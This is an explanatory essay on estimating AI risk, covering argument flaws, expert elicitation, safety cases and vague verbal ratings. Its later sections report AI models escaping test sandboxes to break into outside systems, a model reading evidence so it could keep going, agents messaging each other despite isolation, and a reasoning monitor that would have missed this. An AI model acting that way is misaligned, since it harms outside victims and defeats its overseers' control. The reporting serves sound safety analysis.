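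The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody in his day knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In current AI risk models, a likely flaw is the assumption that the inputs vary independently. Jackson and colleagues find that most models rely on this assumption and few include a justification for it, although a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related.

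*Probing the Improbable* uses particle colliders as its main example. Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into the same material. Physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, partly because high-energy collisions happen naturally in space and have not destroyed the stars. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

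The argument overlooked the fact that nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. But until then, people had run the collider based on an argument that did not establish its safety.

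Later estimates for the Large Hadron Collider in Europe were lower still. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that the physics behind such a figure is mistaken is far greater than the figure, so a judge or regulator can learn little from it about the actual risk.

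### If the added terms are guesses

The obvious objection to the formula is that it replaces a calculated number with two guesses. Nobody can measure the chance of an unknown flaw, and the risk if there is one is even harder to judge, so people can choose values that make the result frightening or comforting. For example, if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 and the risk given a flaw is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, the total ranges from about 2 in a billion to 1 in 100,000.

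The objection shows that the total is not a measurement. But leaving out the added terms is also a guess, and usually a worse one, because it treats their product as negligible. The formula shows that someone who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and claims that the overall risk is no more than about one in a billion, must also defend the claim that the risk given a flaw is no more than about one in a million.

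It also gives limits that do not depend on the harder guess. Even if catastrophe were certain whenever the argument was flawed, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would add at most 1 in 1,000 to the risk. Littlewood and Strigini suggested this worst-case approach as a conservative way to treat doubtful assumptions. If the company could tolerate that added risk, it would not need to estimate the second term.

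Another use of the formula is to ask how large a flaw the decision could tolerate. In the earlier pathway example, independent safeguards gave a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of a billion-dollar breach. If the argument for the safeguards is so badly wrong that they stop nothing, the chance is 1 in 200. With f as the chance of such a flaw, the total is roughly

1 / 200,000 + f / 200

The total stays below the company's limit of 1 in 10,000 only if f is below about 2%. If f is 5%, the total is about 2.5 in 10,000. So the company needs good reasons to be at least 98% sure that the argument has no flaw of this kind, but it does not need an exact value for f. If its engineers cannot give such reasons, the 1 in 200,000 figure does not support the decision to go ahead.

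*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the Challenger launch, replies with the usual defense of risk assessment, that people who must choose have to work with rough numbers. That is right, but having to use the numbers doesn't make them more accurate.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They don't cancel out when a specific mechanism makes one option riskier, as when an agent with access to customer records could leak them.

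They also accept that their own paper might be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that people should take the original one-in-a-billion figure at face value, and a 10% chance that the corrected figure of one in a million is right, the combined estimate is still about 1 in 10 million.

Assessors can reduce the chance that all their arguments are flawed by finding a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The safety report for the European collider partly did this by arguing that black holes would quickly evaporate, that stable ones would probably be harmless for another reason, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain stars. In AI, two arguments often rely on the same assumption, such as that the model cannot hide what it does, so the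 second adds much less.

Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether an argument correctly predicts smaller, more common failures. The company cannot wait for a billion-dollar breach to test its risk model, but the same model should predict how often the AI reviewer catches the agent exposing data in a code change. If it predicts four such cases a month and the logs contain twenty, something in the argument is wrong, and the company should stop relying on the 1 in 200,000 figure until it finds the error.

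## Using expert judgement where data run out

The company can test how often its safeguards miss a backdoor, but it has no data on how often criminals find and use one that gets through, because that has never happened to it. The 1 in 5 chance used in the earlier pathway calculation therefore had to come from someone's judgement. Most risk estimates for AI contain several such numbers, and the way an assessor asks experts for them can change the result.

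### How structured elicitation works

When experts gather in a room to agree on a number, the most senior or most confident person often sets it. Structured elicitation is a family of procedures meant to prevent this. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces its core principles to the Delphi method of 1963, in which experts give estimates over several rounds, see each other's answers anonymously, and talk only under set rules. SaferAI uses a modified version called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

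The company first has to choose the experts. For its question about criminals, it might want a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems), an engineer who works with code agents, and an insurance analyst who has seen real claims. At least some of them should have no stake in the launch.

A question put to experts has to define the event precisely. "Would criminals exploit the backdoor?" is too loose, because one expert may picture a curious teenager and another a ruined company. A better question is "If a backdoor written by the agent goes live on 1 March, what is the chance that an outsider uses it to copy at least 100,000 customer records within a year?" If two experts now answer 5% and 50%, they probably disagree about criminals rather than about the wording.

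Narrower questions are usually easier to answer, but an assessor can split a question too far. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's procedure, warns that experts who estimate small steps may each imagine a different attack, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could happen. Splitting also leaves out routes to the outcome that an expert would have considered when judging it as a whole.

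Each expert answers privately and writes down their reasons. The group then sees all the answers and discusses them, which brings out misreadings and facts that only one person knew. Everyone answers again in private, so that someone with an unpopular view can keep it. The organisers combine the second set of answers.

Most specialists have little practice at expressing uncertainty in numbers, so SaferAI also gives them calibration exercises. A person is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. In a typical exercise, people give ranges for facts they can check afterwards, and most find their ranges were too narrow.

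### Ranges over points, and averages over consensus

Under IDEA, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. Letting experts choose their own confidence level seems to reduce overconfidence, compared with asking everyone for, say, a 90% range.

A best guess by itself can also mislead, because people tend to report the most likely value, which may be far below the average. Suppose an expert thinks that 10 criminal groups a year will probe the company's service, but that it could be as few as 2 or as many as 100. For lopsided quantities like this, SaferAI uses a curve whose mean is

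(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6 = (2 + 40 + 100) / 6 ≈ 24.

The average is more than twice the best guess. An assessor who had collected only best guesses would have planned for 10 groups. The calculation treats 2 and 100 as absolute limits, whereas SaferAI allows for the true number to fall outside an expert's range, with a probability that depends on the expert's stated confidence.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, shows how to publish such ranges. It gives the author's 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, next to those of six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work. Readers can see how far the reviewers differ from the author.

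Suppose five experts put the chance that criminals exploit the backdoor at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. Averaging their answers gives 21%, which makes the yearly chance of a billion-dollar breach 1.1 in 10,000 once the safeguards' shared weakness is included. That is just over the company's limit. A panel pressed to agree might settle on 15%, which would put the chance of a breach under the limit, and the managers would never learn that two of the five experts had said 30% or more.

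Averaging has problems too, since the decision here depends on whether the company uses the mean or the median. The median of the five answers is 10%, which would put the breach at only 0.5 in 10,000. The mean is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be right, and the median is safer if one of them may have misread the question. The company should choose between them before it sees the answers, as with any other criterion. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that all five experts share.

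### How SaferAI got numbers for its cyber models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to models of nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered one of the models, which was for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

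The experts had to translate test scores into real-world effects. For each step of the attack, they saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from a hacking benchmark. For each task, they considered an AI model that could reliably solve tasks up to that difficulty but usually failed harder ones, and estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to succeed at the step. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five difficulty levels, and gave a range and reasons for each. The experts first worked alone, then met online for a discussion run by people with strong forecasting records, and then redid all 50 estimates.

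Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers lay far from the group's average, as people who take disagreement seriously might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline they had been shown, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of difficulty. The experts also differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%.

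To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random and uses that expert's figures for every step, which preserves each expert's overall view. Suppose one expert gives both steps of an attack a 50% chance and another gives both 10%. Averaging their figures for each step and then multiplying gives 30% × 30% = 9%. Multiplying each expert's own figures first gives 25% and 1%, which average 13%.

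For the other eight models, the team replaced the human experts with simulated ones. They wrote five expert profiles, gave each to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had one human expert review the output. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large as theirs.

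Simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did. That could be real agreement, but five profiles running on one network are likely to share its blind spots. In two of the nine scenarios, current AI lowered the modelled risk. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder attackers, and partly because they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. The second cause is a flaw in the elicitation, but its effect on the results can be mistaken for a finding about crime.

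SaferAI tested one of its human reviewers, a cybersecurity expert, by falsifying three of the twelve baseline probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and covered attacks without AI, for which records exist. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that other experts can identify which ones they dispute.

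### Two studies of AI-enabled epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the largest study of expert opinion on whether language models could help someone cause an epidemic. The participants were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under various assumptions:

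| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against misuse of AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped develop it. Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. When the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, it found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the participants' answers and at least five years earlier than most of them had expected.

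One might conclude that experts underestimate AI and that assessors should adjust their figures upwards. A second study complicates this. The non-profit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus, some with only the internet and some with AI models as well. Beforehand, 77 forecasters predicted the results, as told by Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*:

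| | Completed all three core tasks, internet only | With AI models too |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (people with a proven record) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI, and the people who knew most about viruses forecast least accurately. The gaps between the groups of forecasters are noisy, but the groups' order held up in more than three-quarters of the resampled data. The trial was also small. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out that the models of mid-2025 doubled a novice's chances, and later models may help more.

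Experts in the two studies erred in opposite directions. They were too slow to expect high scores on a written test and too quick to expect practical help for beginners, so no single correction factor would fix their estimates. The studies also raise a doubt about the 1.5%. The second study's forecasters answered after AI had matched the virologists, but their median for almost the same event was again 0.3%, without the fivefold rise the first group had predicted. The two groups were mostly different people with a different mix of backgrounds, so the results don't contradict each other.

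### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

When Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff because its tests were no longer conclusive. The model scored 0.613 on one internal research test, above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out parity with an entry-level researcher, and came close to the maximum on most tasks in another. Anthropic asked the staff whether, with better surrounding software and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

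Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff thought the model met the threshold, and it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and that five of them first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and afterwards counted all 16 as saying no.

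Even if all 16 had chosen the lowest answer straight away, the result could not have supported "very low". Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 has to choose the same answer as someone who thinks it is 45%. As METR points out, the answers are compatible with any risk from 0% to 50%.

Adding experts who agree does not lower a panel's risk estimate, whereas additional clean test runs do lower an estimated failure rate. If 16 experts each give an event a 30% chance, the panel's estimate is 30%. A larger panel would make that average more stable but no lower.

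Anthropic has a partial defence, because a model that can replace a junior researcher is still a long way from running a whole research programme, and a catastrophe would need further steps after that. The chance of catastrophe could therefore be very low even if the chance of replacement were 40%. But the conclusion then depends on those further steps, and the count of answers is no evidence about them. The staff's comments are more useful, since staff reported that the model could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. METR adds that AI could speed up research dangerously without full automation, for instance by running every experiment while humans choose the direction.

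A second problem is that Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be right, but people can misread a question in either direction. If three people had overstated the risk through misreading and three had understated it, the follow-up would have corrected only the first three. Staff may also feel more pressure in a direct message than in a form. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges, but had no reason to think that the pressure was strong.

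One of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, published in May 2026, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and that one did not answer the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its report.

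The wording may have nudged people as well. The survey's title and first lines told staff that their answers would help rule the higher risk level in or out, and the crucial question stood in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR proposed these repairs:

- Offer an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or let people write any percentage.
- Ask more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long.
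- Use neutral wording.
- Track other signs of faster progress, such as how efficiently the company trains its models and what it spends on research.

The first repair matters most and requires no extra resources. If all 16 had given a probability of 1% or less, Anthropic could have reported that its staff thought the ability very unlikely. METR would still have had doubts, because it had found in its own trials with software developers that people are poor judges of AI's effect on their work. In this survey, staff estimates of their own productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it needed evidence from outside the report to reach that conclusion. In an elicitation modelled on IDEA, Anthropic would have asked everyone for a range and reasons, shared the answers, and then asked everyone again, including the 11 people it had no wish to question.

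### What a record on near-term questions can establish

The strongest objection to using expert judgement this way is that experts become calibrated through feedback, and nobody gets feedback on events that have never happened. A weather forecaster learns every day whether it rained, but a biosecurity expert who estimates the chance of a man-made epidemic at 0.3% a year could work for a whole career without finding out whether 0.03% or 3% would have been a better estimate.

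The usual response is to score experts on related questions whose answers will soon be known. The company could ask its panel how many times the AI reviewer will catch the agent exposing data next month, or how many of 50 planted backdoors the engineers will find. If an expert answers 20 such questions with ranges, each given with 80% confidence, about 16 ranges should contain the true answer. If only 10 do, the expert is overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 400 times. The company can then widen that expert's other ranges or give them less weight. Near-term questions also help identify experts who do not read definitions or who ignore base rates, as some of SaferAI's nine experts seem to have done.

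The same method fails for rare events, because someone can be badly wrong about them and still score almost perfectly, as Narayanan and Kapoor's forecaster G did. A good record might still indicate better judgement about rare events. Parry and colleagues could test this, because the same people had predicted both the trial and the chance of a major outbreak. The 15 who did best on the trial gave a median of 0.18% for the outbreak, against 0.3% for everyone. But the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. The people who best predicted how novices would do in a laboratory still disagreed widely about epidemics, which also depend on who wants to cause one and how governments respond.

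When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their estimates for hypothetical future trials were also much closer together than before. They had learned the results and each other's forecasts at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of these changes came from the evidence and how much from following the group.

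The objection is therefore right about the figure of 0.3% on its own, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Some people use such figures anyway because they have nothing better. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes the forecasts from the 2022 extinction tournament as its gold standard for biological catastrophe, while granting that they may be wrong.

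The objection has less force against what experts say would change their minds. Parry and colleagues' forecasters said they would raise their estimate of the outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. They have committed in advance to how they would interpret that result, and somebody can run the trial. The company can, for example, ask its own panel how far the 21% estimate should rise if criminals are found to be scanning for the kind of flaws its agent tends to leave.

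## Stating the conclusion and revising it when events contradict it

The company now has its pathways, its test results and its experts' 21%, and its managers want to know whether they may connect the code agent to the live service. On these figures the answer is still no, because the yearly chance of a billion-dollar breach comes to 1.1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the engineers then separate the safeguards further, so that a single cause defeats all three 1% of the time instead of 2%. Together the safeguards now miss 11 backdoors in 1,000, and the chance of the breach falls to

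0.025 × 0.21 × 0.011 ≈ 0.00006, or about 0.6 in 10,000.

The company's managers would learn more from a document that gives a figure for the risk, the reasons for believing it and the findings that would overturn it than from being told that the risk is "low".

### How a safety case links claims to evidence

Engineers call such a document a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers have since written them for aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings.

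The author starts with one main claim and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the code agent, the main claim is that the chance of a billion-dollar breach in the year from 1 March is below 1 in 10,000. Three smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that the agent writes a dangerous backdoor this year is at most 1 in 40 | Test runs in a sealed copy of the company's systems | The test tasks came from last year's real work | The agent behaves differently on the live service |
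| The safeguards together miss at most 11 backdoors in 1,000 | Trials with planted backdoors, and a check of who can switch the safeguards off | The planted backdoors are as hard to find as the agent's own | The agent writes subtler backdoors than the testers did |
| The chance that an outsider exploits a backdoor that gets through is about 21% | Five experts' estimates | The experts first answered separately, and some have no stake in the launch | Criminals start scanning for the flaws that the agent tends to leave |

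The third column is the argument, and authors sometimes leave it out. Feakins and colleagues found a published template for AI that put evidence under the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Even if the safeguards stop 989 of 1,000 planted backdoors, the company needs a reason to think that the agent's own backdoors are no harder to find before it can draw a conclusion about the agent.

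Safety engineers call an entry in the last column a defeater. Some defeaters contradict the claim, as when an engineer finds that several of the agent's backdoors have reached the live service. Others undermine the evidence, as when the reviewers knew which week the trial would take place. A defeater can also break the link between the evidence and the claim, as when the agent writes subtler backdoors than the testers did. The author should write defeaters down before the results arrive and note whether anyone has looked for each one. If nobody has, the author should record that too, so that managers can see which part of the case they are taking on trust.

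### The complaint about one-sided evidence

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had treated the work largely as paperwork and had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. NASA's managers had reasoned in much the same way about the shuttle's O-rings.

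Nancy Leveson, who had tested the redundant programs with John Knight, argued that someone whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so engineers should ask how it could be unsafe. Feakins and colleagues report a similar worry from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

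The usual remedy is to have someone other than the author look for flaws in the safety case, and to print that person's objections next to the answers. Engineers also keep a hazard log, which lists known dangers with an owner and an action for each, so that nobody can drop an inconvenient one between drafts. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases". Some AI researchers have proposed reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case, but Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. That is a reason to be cautious about the format, but an opposing document is still worth having because it addresses the problem directly and costs little compared with training a model.

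### What Feakins, Habli and Morgan find wrong with AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues come from the field that invented safety cases, and they think AI researchers have borrowed the name without most of the practice. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, which they supplement with tests such as firing birds into it. The argument in AI safety cases tends to be that a finished model is safe to release because testers did not find it doing anything dangerous. They write that this would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry.

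The company's decision never to give the code agent administrator rights is evidence of this missing kind. It removes some pathways altogether, whereas 10,000 clean runs only put an upper bound on how often the agent is likely to take them. Feakins and colleagues want developers to record such decisions from before training until they retire the model. These include what to leave out of the training data and whether to choose a design whose written reasoning people can no longer follow.

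AI researchers justify safety cases by their long use in aviation and nuclear power. The paper's sharpest point is that researchers can't claim that track record if they leave out the hazard analysis and design records that accompany a safety case in those industries. The result is then what the paper calls "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision.

The criticism is fair, but AI developers can follow the advice only in part. An engineer can argue from a design because the design explains how the engine behaves. Nobody can yet argue that way from a neural network's training recipe to its behaviour, so AI developers will keep relying on tests more than engine makers do. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work well on such systems. The long use of safety cases also doesn't prove that they prevent accidents, as the Nimrod safety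 case showed.

Two of the practices the paper borrows would work for AI today. One is that the safety case should name the person who accepts the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all the safeguards. The paper cites work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, used a training method to cut scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims of its own) from over 10% to under 1%. Somebody still has to decide whether the remaining scheming is acceptable.

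The other practice is the British rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". It requires the risk owner to keep adding safeguards until the burden of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Feakins and colleagues think the rule helps with extinction, where the harm seems infinite and multiplying it by any probability gives no guidance. It helps less than they suggest, because someone still has to estimate how much each safeguard lowers the risk.

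OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require a safety case earlier, before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This partly addresses the complaint about timing, and the run would stop by default without an adequate case. But a safety case is harder to write for a training run than for a release, because the model changes every day. A case that engineers write on Monday may no longer describe the model on Friday. The engineers would have to state how long the case applies, for instance until the model's score on a hacking test rises by a specified amount, and rewrite it once that limit is reached.

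Even a good format depends on the people who fill it in. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026. Robinson said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, and that fixing this depended more on their culture than on specific rules. Feakins and colleagues suggest that culture matters more for powerful systems, because a developer that cannot see inside such a system depends more on careful staff. They criticise one AI proposal for implying that arguments from an organisation's culture matter only for weaker systems.

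### What "very low" leaves open

Developers mostly state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would substantially contribute to later catastrophes. Different readers can take this phrase, like "negligible" alone, to mean very different probabilities.

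In 1951, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent and his colleagues wrote of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Kent asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Official scales now attach numbers to such words, but they are too coarse for very small probabilities. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for a chance of up to 10%, and US intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Neither scale has separate words for 1 in 200 and 1 in a million, and the company's limit lies between those probabilities.

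Leaving out the time period matters as much. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a month sounds small, but over ten years it adds up to 11%. Some assessors date their evidence. Bowman and colleagues drew largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside four developers, covers 16 February to 16 March. These dates show how old the evidence is, but readers also need to know how far ahead the conclusion is meant to hold.

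The description of the harm can be vague too. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that could greatly raise the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by half. That would add 1 in 2,000 if the chance is otherwise 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 20 if it is otherwise 1 in 10. Anthropic concluded that its risks were low and that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. With harms this large, the result of such a test depends on how low the risk is, and readers can't tell that from the word "low".

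A verbal rating can also make it hard to distinguish the size of a risk from the assessor's confidence in the estimate. Anthropic's February summary rated sabotage "very low but not negligible" and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Only the second rating states the uncertainty separately, so readers of the first can't tell whether Anthropic was confident that the risk was small or unsure about a somewhat larger one.

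Here is how the pilot report's sentence might look in a form that people can check, with invented numbers:

> We estimate a 1 in 5,000 chance that, between 1 November 2025 and 30 April 2026, one of our models will act against our wishes and cause more than $1 billion of damage. We are 80% confident that reviewers with full access would put this chance between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500. We are 95% confident that none of our models will gain unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems in that period. We will publish the outcome by 31 May and correct it if we later learn of a case we missed.

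The first sentence narrows the original, because sabotage might contribute to a catastrophe years later without doing any visible damage by April. The event it describes is also so improbable that we would learn little from its not happening. The third sentence makes up for this with a prediction about events that would happen earlier and more often if the assessment were wrong. That prediction would have failed, because Claude models broke into outside systems in January and April 2026. Anthropic did not find out until July and August, so on 31 May it would have reported that the prediction had held. This delay is the reason for the promise in the last sentence.

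### The filters that nobody had checked

In the same February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included filters that block dangerous answers as the model writes them, and manual vetting of users exempt from the filters.

The contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models were exempt in practice, and the company had not vetted them. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access and that most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had hired them, many without screening that would have stopped even a less capable attacker. Anthropic later admitted that someone with bad intentions could probably have got such a job. It had not treated the contractors' platforms as a source of risk in its February report, so the report's estimates did not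 cover them.

The Next Web does not report what first led Anthropic to notice the gap. It ended in April 2026, but because the logs were missing, Anthropic had to work out afterwards what had passed through it. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent on the platforms during the eleven months. Staff then read the flagged conversations, except those from Anthropic's own teams or authorised testing.

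They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic still changed its February verdict to "low" in the August report. It was right to do so, because the verdict concerned what could have happened, and the company was probably lucky in its contractors. Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have other failures of this sort that it didn't know about. It already knew of one on the same platforms. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained an access key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the biological filters.

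### Tests that were not sealed off

Anthropic told its models in the hacking tests that they had no internet access. Both Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, mistakenly believed this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Nobody had checked every route out of the test environment beforehand or monitored the logs during the tests.

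Anthropic started its review only because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in of its own on 21 July. It opened the review on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests that day and identified three incidents the next day. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything. In its August risk report, Anthropic relies on its monitoring to notice serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz asks how sure Anthropic can be of that, when it had overlooked these incidents until after OpenAI's disclosure.

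Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents also needed revision. On 30 July Anthropic wrote that they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. According to a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic told Congress much the same and later walked it back. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems as well: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

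In September Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same evidence piece by piece and without the run's history, were much more likely to judge the internet real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. It conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude had written.

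The incidents also exposed gaps in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents, and the monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated. Anthropic's audits before release had also given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with mixed evidence about whether it was real and no way to solve it within the rules. In a reconstruction of the incident, Mythos 5 did serious harm about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%, though the models may act differently on the real internet.

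Anthropic also had to correct its count of incidents from three to four. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, lawmakers had asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic found the fourth while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. The search also picked up all four known cases, which is a modest check that it worked.

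OpenAI failed in a different way, by relying on an isolated environment to contain its models while testing how well they could break into things. It was assuming the answer to the question the test was meant to settle. The models got out through a flaw that nobody had known about and reached Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI had also tried to isolate the agents from each other, but METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

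The warnings in these cases came from a victim, a rival's announcement, a tip and a request for transcripts, not from the developer's routine monitoring.

### Raising a rating because of doubt

The incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty. The code agent shows how both statements can be true.

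If the company's argument is sound, the chance of a billion-dollar breach is 0.6 in 10,000. If the argument is so wrong that the safeguards stop nothing, the chance is about 1 in 190. Suppose the company puts the chance of such a flaw at 0.5%, which brings the total to 0.8 in 10,000. Then an engineer discovers that the test environment was open to the internet, and the company judges that a lapse like this is ten times as likely if its argument is badly flawed as if it is sound. The chance of a flaw rises to 4.8%, and the total becomes

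0.952 × 0.00006 + 0.048 × 0.00525 ≈ 0.0003, or about 3 in 10,000.

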